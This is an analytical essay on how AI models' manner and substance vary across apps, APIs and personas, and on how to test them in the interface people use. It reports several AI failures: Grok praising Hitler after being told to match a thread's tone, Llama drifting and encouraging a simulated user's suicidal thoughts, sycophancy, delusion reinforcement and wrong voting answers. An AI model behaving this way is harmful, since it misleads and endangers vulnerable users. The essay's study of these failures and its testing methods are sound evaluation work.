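| The work tool skips the sympathy that the chat app offers | Manner, unless the person is in danger | The help itself is the same |
| A hospital tool gives details that a public app withholds | Substance, but justified | The login changes who is asking |
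| A companion app agrees that one tablet can't hurt, and a search summary advises checking first | Substance, and a fault | The tablets and the risk are the same |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly classes tone and style as guidelines, which context alone can change, but lets only an explicit instruction override truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI doesn't want the latter two to "quietly drift based on vibes", and argues that requiring an instruction keeps any change visible.

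That works when the user gives the instruction. When a developer gives it, the person using the app may not know that the model would normally have taken a different view.

### Prompts, separate models and personality menus

The easiest way to vary behavior across products is to use one model and write a system prompt for each product. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, and anyone with access can read it.

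Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The one it published for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 included instructions about both manner and substance. Anthropic asked Claude to avoid lists in small talk and not to open by praising the user's question, but also to care about people's wellbeing and avoid encouraging self-destructive behavior. The company notes that these prompts don't apply to the API, so when a developer uses the same model there, any concern for the user has to come from training or from the developer.

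Anthropic offers programmers a toolkit for building their own agents, based on its coding tool, Claude Code. They can keep Claude Code's system prompt, write their own, or accept a minimal one. Anthropic recommends keeping Claude Code's prompt for coding tools where a person watches and steers the work. It recommends writing a new prompt if people will see the output outside a terminal, the agent needs its own name and role, or it acts without a human approving each step.

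One exception is an automated job that fixes formatting errors in code. It can keep Claude Code's prompt even though nobody is watching, because the prompt is mostly about coding and the job is still coding. For Anthropic, then, the task can matter more than who receives the output.

Replacing a prompt can remove more than the developer intended. Claude Code's prompt includes security and safety instructions, which the minimal prompt leaves out, and a custom prompt contains only what the developer wrote. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code adds reminders to the conversation during a session, such as a note that a file has changed, and that its normal prompt explains what these are. A developer who replaces that prompt has to explain the reminders again, which few would think to do before something went wrong. Otherwise, Claude may have no way of knowing that they come from the application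 and not from the user.

Prompts can also contradict each other. A developer might ask for commit messages (short notes describing a code change) with nothing added at the end, while Claude Code's built-in instructions still call for a line crediting Claude.

A new prompt may not take effect immediately. If a developer edits the prompt and resumes an old session, Claude Code by default keeps using the old version until it next condenses the conversation. A company that corrects a safety problem by editing a prompt should therefore check that existing sessions receive the correction. For urgent changes, Anthropic advises putting the new instructions in the conversation itself.

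A company can instead train separate versions of a model, as OpenAI has done for coding and chat. In September 2025 it released GPT-5-Codex, which it recommended only for coding agents, and it tunes models such as GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday use in ChatGPT. A coding model can learn habits that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as when to stop editing and run the tests.

But training meant to change one trait often changes others. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models became less accurate. Each separately tuned model therefore needs a full set of tests on the substance of its answers, and a company that fixes a fault in one model has to check whether the others share it.

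Personality settings let users choose the model's character. OpenAI added four to ChatGPT in August 2025, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and by November the menu had eight options, including the default. People know what they like better than a company does, but they choose a personality once and then use it for everything. Someone who picked the cynical one for fun will still have it switched on when they write that their mother has died, so the model has to detect that cynicism is inappropriate then.

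OpenAI reported at launch that all four personalities met its internal standard for avoiding flattery. This is the right kind of check because it tests whether a value holds when the manner changes. But other behavior could change too. A cynical personality might dismiss a worry about a medicine too quickly, and a friendly one might be too quick to reassure the user.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost |
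|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt per product | Quick to change and easy to read | Anything that exists only in the prompt disappears when someone replaces it |
| A separate model per product | Can learn habits that are hard to describe | Training for one habit can change others |
| A personality menu | People get the manner they like | The chosen manner follows them into moments it doesn't suit |

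Companies can combine different models, products and personalities, but this multiplies the testing. Two models, five products and eight personalities make 80 combinations. At 500 test questions each, that is 40,000 answers to judge every time the company updates its models.

These drawbacks suggest using prompts and settings to control the model's manner, because a mistake there does limited damage and is easy to undo. Substance belongs in training, so that it survives when a developer deletes the prompt. The company can repeat the most important points in the prompt as a backup.

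### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants the model to have a single character, with the same values and underlying personality everywhere, even as it adapts its tone and style to the setting or takes on a different persona at a developer's request. Anthropic compares this to an actor, who remains the same person in every part. The comparison works well for a short exchange but less well for a companion app, where the model may play one part every night for months with someone who would rather not think of it as a performance.

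OpenAI moved away from describing a personality when it revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new version with the one from August. OpenAI removed the August version's chapter on style, in which it had asked the model to love humanity, be warm, use Markdown formatting, and keep spoken replies brief and conversational. It now organizes the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and acting with care. It deliberately left many details of style and personality open.

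Under "act with care", OpenAI added a principle that the model should follow the social and professional norms of its setting. OpenAI also wants the model to consider people other than the user, including those mentioned in the work and those who will rely on the result. A model that did this well could keep an invoice record plain and a condolence letter gentle without a separate rule for either. These expectations are close to asking the model to recognize the interface genre.

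Norms are most useful in settings where people already agree on them. Most people know roughly how a business email should sound. But the people Degachi and colleagues watched using chat-based search had no shared idea of what the system was, so a model looking for the relevant norm there wouldn't find much. A designer of a new kind of interface will probably have to decide what is appropriate and write it down.

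OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and considers this more important now that the models take more consequential actions. It also explained in March 2026 that some of its written rules only made up for the weaknesses of older models. For example, it once had to ask models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training. The rule about brief spoken replies may be another such rule, since a capable model can infer from the fact that someone is listening that it should be brief.

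In the same March article, though, OpenAI argued that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. If a voice product rambles, its developer can no longer point to a published rule against this. The loss is small because the developer can replace the rule with one line in their own prompt. It would be much larger if OpenAI had left truthfulness unspecified too.

According to Newsroom America, users and developers can ask OpenAI's model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because they would probably like to hear it. OpenAI also requires the model to cooperate with human oversight in every setting. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test, so that it behaves the same way in testing and in use. Without that consistency, a company could test a product thoroughly and still not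 know how it will behave with customers.

Mowshowitz objects to what OpenAI counted as style. "Love humanity" and "be curious" used to have their own sections, and Mowshowitz would have given them more authority instead of removing them: "Loving humanity is not a ‘style’ to then retire." Mowshowitz also thinks the contrast with Claude's constitution has, if anything, grown.

The levels of authority OpenAI assigns to its rules support the objection. Mowshowitz points out that "love humanity" was a user-level rule, which is stronger than a guideline. OpenAI put it in the chapter on style but gave it the same authority as truthfulness.

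Under the manner/substance test, loving humanity can count as either, depending on what it makes a model do. If it only makes the model write "I'm so sorry to hear that", it is manner, and users can reasonably have as much or as little of it as they like. It is substance if it makes a coding agent stop and check after noticing that the script it is about to run would send 4,000 patients someone else's test results. In that case, it would matter most in programmatic use, where no one is there to read expressions of sympathy.

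OpenAI has kept part of this in its new principle about people affected by the work. A model trained on that principle might treat the patients as well as one trained to care about people in general, or it might do so only in situations that resemble its training examples. Finding out would require comparing models trained each way. Mowshowitz considers the old and new documents similar overall in philosophy and practice, so models' behavior may change only modestly.

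### Whether a role changes what the model owes people

A different objection is that no single character could be right for every role, because people in different relationships owe each other different things. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) bases its account on four functions of relationships: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Friends, for example, help each other without keeping track of favors, while a buyer and a seller expect a fair exchange. A boss may give orders to an employee, but not the reverse. So whether behavior is appropriate depends on the relationship and on each side's place in it.

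Earp and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells a chatbot that they feel incredibly lonely and depressed, don't know what to do anymore, and have no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and suggests looking for other resources. This reply would look like a malfunction in an app that screens people for mental health problems. Earp and colleagues think it might look like a sensible limit in a chatbot for math tutoring or financial advice, because it keeps the conversation on its purpose.

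They are right that the role matters, but the reply isn't good enough for a math tutor either. A human tutor who heard this from a student wouldn't go straight back to fractions. The user has also said something that could be an early sign of danger. A tutoring app could reply:

> I'm really sorry you're feeling this low. The math can wait. I'm only set up to help with math, but I don't want you to deal with this alone. If you might hurt yourself, I urge you to call or text a crisis line now. Otherwise, is there a teacher or relative you could tell today?

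This tutor still doesn't act as a counselor. The role limits how much help it gives, but not whether it takes the message seriously.

Other roles create a real conflict. Earp and colleagues mention sales agents and gaming opponents among the jobs chatbots now do. A shop's sales bot has no duty to tell customers which shop sells the cheapest heater, as a knowledgeable friend would, and most customers know that. An opponent in a card game is supposed to bluff. If "concern for the user" meant giving the same amount of help everywhere, no model could do all these jobs with one set of values.

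A minimum standard is easier to hold constant across interfaces. The sales bot can leave out a competitor's prices, but it can't say that a recalled heater is safe. The card player can bluff about its hand, because both players accept bluffing as part of the game, but it can't mislead the other player about whether the game costs real money. A role can also add duties above that minimum. A tutor, for example, should notice when a student is only copying answers. The role is therefore one of the facts that can justify a difference in behavior under the manner/substance test.

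This only works if people know which role they are dealing with, and they judge that partly from the model's manner. Suppose the shop gives its sales bot the voice of a companion app, and the bot asks about the customer's day and remembers their children's names. The customer may reasonably expect a friend's advice about heaters and get a seller's. They could be misled even if everything the bot said was true. So a company isn't quite free to choose any manner, because a warm one can suggest loyalty that the product doesn't offer. Earp and colleagues also stress that these relationships are layered, with the provider standing between the person and the AI and shaping what the AI does.

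A single trained character has an advantage when the role changes partway through a conversation. A person may ask a chat app for help with a spreadsheet, mention that it is for dividing property in a divorce, and end up talking about their children. No product prompt can anticipate every turn. A model with a stable character can move between these roles itself, so the person doesn't have to start again with an unfamiliar character.

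### How firmly training holds the character

The best evidence on whether a trained character remains stable comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They examined the internal states of three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to measure how far each was from its usual character at any moment.

As a model produces text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, ranging from reviewer to ghost. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that didn't really play the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to find its position in the model's internal space. They found the position of the model's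 default character, the Assistant, in the same way, using system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.

They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The roles lined up in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The Assistant was close to one end of this direction. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other main directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the line from the average of the roles to the Assistant.

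They could then track a model's position on this line during a conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks. They reliably moved away when a user revealed strong emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one test, Llama drifted further from the Assistant end as it talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

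This makes it harder to use one character everywhere. The character is most stable in a coding tool or a search box, where little depends on it, and least stable in the kind of late-night conversation people have with a companion app. Microsoft's trouble with Bing Chat in long sessions fits this pattern. A company that tests its model mostly on short tasks, where the character is easiest to maintain, could wrongly conclude that it is stable everywhere.

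The researchers also pushed the models along the line artificially. An unaltered model assigned the role of a lawyer in its system prompt typically offered legal help but still described itself as a language model. A small push away from the Assistant end made models more likely to take on a role completely, and a larger one often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical way. Keeping activations within their normal range, which the researchers call activation capping, reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

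A model's position on the axis doesn't measure its values, however. A model voicing a ghost in a children's game can be far from the Assistant without writing anything harmful. The main directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording. The three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how far the leading commercial models drift. Lu and colleagues conclude that training steers a model toward a particular character but "only loosely tethers" it to that character.

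Their results can still help someone writing a product prompt. Asking for a careful reviewer keeps the model close to its usual character, but asking for an ancient oracle probably moves it further away, so that prompt needs more testing. The default characters also differed between models. Gemma's was calm and methodical, Qwen's was more like a teacher, and Llama's was warmer and more diplomatic. A developer who moves the same prompt to another company's model should expect a somewhat different personality.

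Other researchers have measured how well models follow the rules their own developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) reports compliance gaps of up to 20% in an audit of 16 models from six developers. The audit covered more than 100 rules, and each developer's own models judged the answers. OpenAI released its own test suite for the Model Spec in March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reports that compliance has broadly improved from one model to the next, though newer models benefit slightly from being tested on more recent rules.

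OpenAI also says that gaps remain because training can't cover every situation, and because a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason, then behave differently somewhere new. Suppose a model has learned to be careful about medicines only in conversations that look like a chat app. It would pass every test run in a chat app but could still be careless on a smart speaker. Overall compliance scores can hide this problem because they don't measure whether a model keeps the same values across products.

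### Grok on X in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its model Grok in an app, through an API, and as an account on the social network X that replies to people who tag it. On July 8, 2025, the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

Four days later xAI apologized. It blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot on X, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. For about 16 hours, the update had brought back old instructions to reply like a human, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI concluded that these instructions had led the bot to put being engaging ahead of its core values, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread even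 when they were hateful.

Most of these instructions seem to be about manner. Matching someone's tone is ordinary advice for a social media account and harmless in a thread about football, but a bot that does it in a thread full of hatred ends up matching the opinions too. A company therefore has to apply the manner/substance test to what the model writes when it follows the prompt, in the places where people will use it, and not to the prompt itself.

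The explanation also doesn't clear the model as completely as xAI suggested. The prompt set off the failure, but if a request to match the tone of a thread is enough to make a model praise Hitler, its training hasn't fixed its values very firmly. A model with a more stable character would have picked up the slang without praising Hitler.

The trouble also spread to another product. Later that month, xAI reported that when people asked Grok 4, its newest model, for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", and could base its answer on them. Giving two products separate prompts doesn't fully separate them if one publishes text that the other can read.

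Openness about prompts helps, but it has limits. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The July failure came less than two months later. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT and its other first-party products to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise would rule out a deliberate political slant, but not an accident like xAI's, and it doesn't cover other developers' apps.

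A change to a product's prompt therefore needs the same caution as a new model. The company should repeat its tests for substance in that product before releasing the change to everyone, start with a small group, and be able to reverse the change in minutes. For a bot that replies in public, the tests should include threads where other people are already behaving badly, because an instruction to match the tone does the most damage there.

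## Testing behavior in the interface people use

A test of Grok through its API would probably have missed the "MechaHitler" posts, because the faulty instructions were in the code that ran the bot on X. Most published tests of model behavior could miss similar problems. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to praise or agree with people too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers tested models mainly through the API.

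Researchers have had practical reasons to test models through an API instead of the apps people use. A script can send thousands of questions through an API overnight, with a system prompt the researcher chooses. Apps are built for people, and some companies forbid automated use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested both, and kept to 150 questions every three hours to respect the companies' limits. At that rate, asking 1,000 questions five times each would take 100 hours.

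### What an API test leaves out

A plain API request leaves out much of what an app adds. It has no product system prompt unless the tester writes one, and no memory of the user's earlier chats. It goes to the model the tester named, while an app may send a sensitive message to a different model. It may also skip the app's input and output filters and anything the app displays around the answer.

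Copying the app's system prompt into an API test doesn't fully reproduce the app's behavior. Wang and colleagues sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both in the app and through the API. The benchmarks covered general ability, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. The researchers turned off memory, opened a new chat for every question, and sent each question to the two interfaces within seconds of each other. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

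The researchers then added publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. The API's answers now varied from run to run about as much as the app's did, but the average absolute gap between the API's and the app's scores only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Even so, an outside tester can't assume that adding the right system prompt makes the API behave like the app.

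Memory is even harder to reproduce because it differs for every user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describes one solution, which is to have real users paste the test questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts.

### ChatGPT in the app and through the API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. The study used 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five raised conspiracy theories, and four were more open-ended. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but wouldn't start it.

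Each opening started a 20-turn conversation with GPT-4o and another with GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply. They looked for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming things down, moving to a safer topic and referring the person to help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. The table shows the human graders' average total per reply:

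| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the person to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o referred people to help far more in the app than through the API. On a scale that gives stronger referrals more points, it scored about 227 over 280 replies in the app and about 6 over 280 replies through the API. The exact ratio, about 40 to 1, means little because the API score is close to zero and the app's average of about 0.8 points per reply has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.5. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app than through the API, but its differences were smaller and could be chance, since each condition had only 14 conversations.

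Someone who tested only through the API would have misjudged what OpenAI had improved. In the API, referrals went from almost none with GPT-4o to 1.50 with GPT-5. In the app, the number barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.85, but the timing did change. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's rose and peaked near the end, when a person who was getting worse would need them more.

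The API results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior through the API. By October, on the same 14 openings, it showed much more protective behavior than harmful behavior. The endpoint (the address developers send requests to) had the same name both times, but OpenAI says it points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model may have changed.

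The study has limits besides its size. Nobody checked Kimi K2's messages against those of real people in distress, and the app conversations ran without memory, a feature that might make delusions worse. The two human graders agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was much better for referrals to help (0.68) and almost absent for harmful advice (0.09), so the result for referrals is more reliable than the overall figure suggests.

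Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't prove that the app and the API ran the same model. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there was no sign that this happened through the API. Some of the app's referrals may therefore have come from a different model. That matters a great deal to a developer who plans to build a support line on GPT-4o through the API, but not to someone judging ChatGPT as a product, since users get the referral either way.

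### Why there is no simple correction

The differences between the app and the API are too irregular for testers to predict app results by subtracting a few points from API results.

Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in their apps and through their APIs, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average across four kinds of sycophancy, three of the models were more sycophantic in the app: ChatGPT (82% of responses, against 64% through the API), Claude (64% against 45%) and Gemini (57% against 47%). DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app (61% against 68%).

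The largest difference came from a test in which each conflict appeared twice, once from each side. A model that told both narrators they were in the right counted as sycophantic. DeepSeek did this for 82% of the conflicts through the API and 43% in the app. This measure is the most convincing of the four, because the two narrators can't both be right by the forum's standard. The other three count replies that validate feelings or soften criticism, which can be ordinary kindness.

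The direction can also change between versions of a model. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two versions of ChatGPT, three times in each interface. They counted how often the answer invited another turn, by asking for information or offering to produce something more:

| Answers that invite another turn | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 71% | 98% |
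| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 67% |

A reviewer who used the API to check for needless follow-up offers would have judged the first version too leniently and the second too harshly. The medical content of the answers, such as the conditions and tests they mentioned, differed much less between interfaces. Under the manner/substance test, most of the differences Pu and colleagues found were in manner.

Models' rankings can also change between interfaces. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on a social bias benchmark through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% against 93.9%). A company choosing between two models with similar API scores could easily pick the worse one for its app.

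*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models scored lower for hostility on psychological questionnaires when researchers used the API than when they used the app, so models aren't reliably more restrained in apps.

### The dispute over voting answers

In October 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voting questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers said they had gotten similar results on the web.

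Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* describes a banner on Claude.ai that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Someone who receives only text through the API won't see it. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now also includes voting information, with registration deadlines and polling places that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

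But if the web results were comparable, Claude's answers were no more accurate on the web. Both sides could be right, since a voter on Claude.ai might read the wrong deadline next to a link to the correct one. That counts as a failure if testers score only the text, but it might not if they score the whole screen. Scoring the screen is a fairer test of the product, but few people click links next to an AI answer, so a wrong date should still count as an error even when a banner links to the right one.

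Companies raised the same objection before the 2024 election. According to VOA, Google said Gemini might perform differently through the API than in its own app, and Meta said its public assistant would have given researchers more accurate answers. Testers writing in the Las Vegas Sun that year accepted that API and app results don't always match, but pointed out that other AI services run on the APIs. A wrong deadline from the API can still reach a voter through a local news site's chatbot, without any banner. API results are therefore worth publishing, as long as testers state that they describe the API.

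### A test procedure

For a product built on someone else's API, the interface to test is the finished product, with its own prompt and filters. The same steps work for any interface:

1. Choose prompts from the interface's real use, and add rare ones where a mistake would be serious.
2. Decide what must stay the same between interfaces, and record it.
3. Write down what a good answer looks like in each setting before anyone grades.
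4. Include conversations as long as the ones people actually have.
5. Repeat the test after every update, and on a schedule in case of updates nobody announced.

People can use an interface in ways that test designers don't expect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations on Claude.ai. They more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. A test made up of "Who should I vote for?" prompts would therefore mostly examine a request that people rarely make.

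What people use an interface for also changes over time. Elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations in that week, but in more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races. A prompt set drawn from a quiet month would include too few of these conversations.

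Prompts from real use make interfaces hard to compare, because people type differently in each one. If search queries are short and chat messages are long, a difference in the answers may come from the prompts rather than the interface. It helps to test each interface with prompts typical of its own users, to see whether it serves them, and then to run the same prompts in every interface, to see what the interface itself changes.

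For the shared set, the tester should hold constant the date, subscription plan, country, memory setting and access to web search. The product's system prompt, filters and routing should stay as users get them, because they are part of what the test is meant to measure. Each prompt needs several runs, each in a new chat. Klem and Peters submitted prompts to apps three times and graded the responses for validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the user's framing. All three responses got the same grade in only 76% of cases.

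The scoring standard has to fit the setting. For the ibuprofen question, it might look like this:

| Interface | The answer passes if |
|---|---|
| Search summary | The advice to check with a pharmacist is visible without a click |
| Smart speaker | The advice comes first and makes sense to someone who hears it once |
| Chat app | The model gives the advice, and adjusts it correctly when the person names the tablets |
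| Pharmacy's two-line display | The advice fits on two lines, in the format the software expects |

Graders shouldn't know which interface an answer came from, but headings and emoji can reveal it. Wang and colleagues removed the formatting before grading. That works for judging facts and advice, but someone then has to judge the format separately, on the screen where people would see it. Before anyone compares interfaces, two people should grade the same sample. If they agree as poorly as Kirgis and colleagues' graders did about harmful advice, the definition of the behavior being graded needs rewriting first.

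Short tests can mislead even when they are otherwise well designed. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o at first reinforced delusions much more through the API than in the app, but after the fifteenth turn it did so about equally in both. A five-turn test would have made the app look safer than it was.

Testers should also date their results, because a model's behavior can change in one interface and not another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but on the web the model often gave the claim a zero. Repeating the whole test every week would be expensive, so a company could run 50 fixed prompts weekly and the full set whenever those results change.

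### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a company sends 200 prompts to its search page and 200 to its chat app, then counts how many answers contain a hedge. It finds hedges in 60 answers from the search page (30%) and 90 from the chat app (45%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be luck. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048,

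or 4.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24. The chat app very probably does hedge more on prompts like these, but the true gap could be small or large. The calculation treats the 200 prompts as independent. Running each one three times would not turn them into 600, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

Now suppose that both interfaces received the same 200 prompts. The company can then match the answers:

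| | Chat app hedged | Chat app didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page hedged | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Search page didn't | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The interfaces agreed on 150 prompts, so the gap comes entirely from the other 50. The standard error is now

√(50 − 30² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.034,

where 50 is the number of disagreements and 30 is the difference between 40 and 10. The interval narrows to about 8 to 22 points. Pairing helps because some questions attract a hedge anywhere, and matching the answers removes that variation from the comparison. It also rules out the possibility that one interface simply got harder questions. If the two interfaces' hedges had nothing to do with each other, pairing would leave the interval as wide as before.

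A company that compares 20 behaviors this way should expect about one 95% interval to exclude zero by chance, even if the interface makes no difference. It should choose the most important comparisons in advance or require stronger evidence for each one.

Even if the 15-point gap were certain, it wouldn't show which interface warns people better. Suppose that 40 of the 200 answers are wrong in each interface. If the search page hedges 35 of its wrong answers, only 5 of its 140 unhedged answers are wrong (4%). If the chat app hedges 25 of its wrong answers, 15 of its 110 unhedged answers are wrong (14%). In this case, the search page warns people better even though it hedges less often. With different numbers, the chat app could do better.

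The behavior could also be appropriate in both interfaces. A chat answer three times as long as the summary makes more claims, and one of them may need a hedge that the summary didn't need.

The company therefore has to read the answers to the 50 prompts on which the interfaces disagreed. The search page needs fixing if it left out "it depends on which tablets you take" when the advice did depend on them, and the chat app needs fixing if it added "I'm only an AI" when giving the year the Titanic sank.
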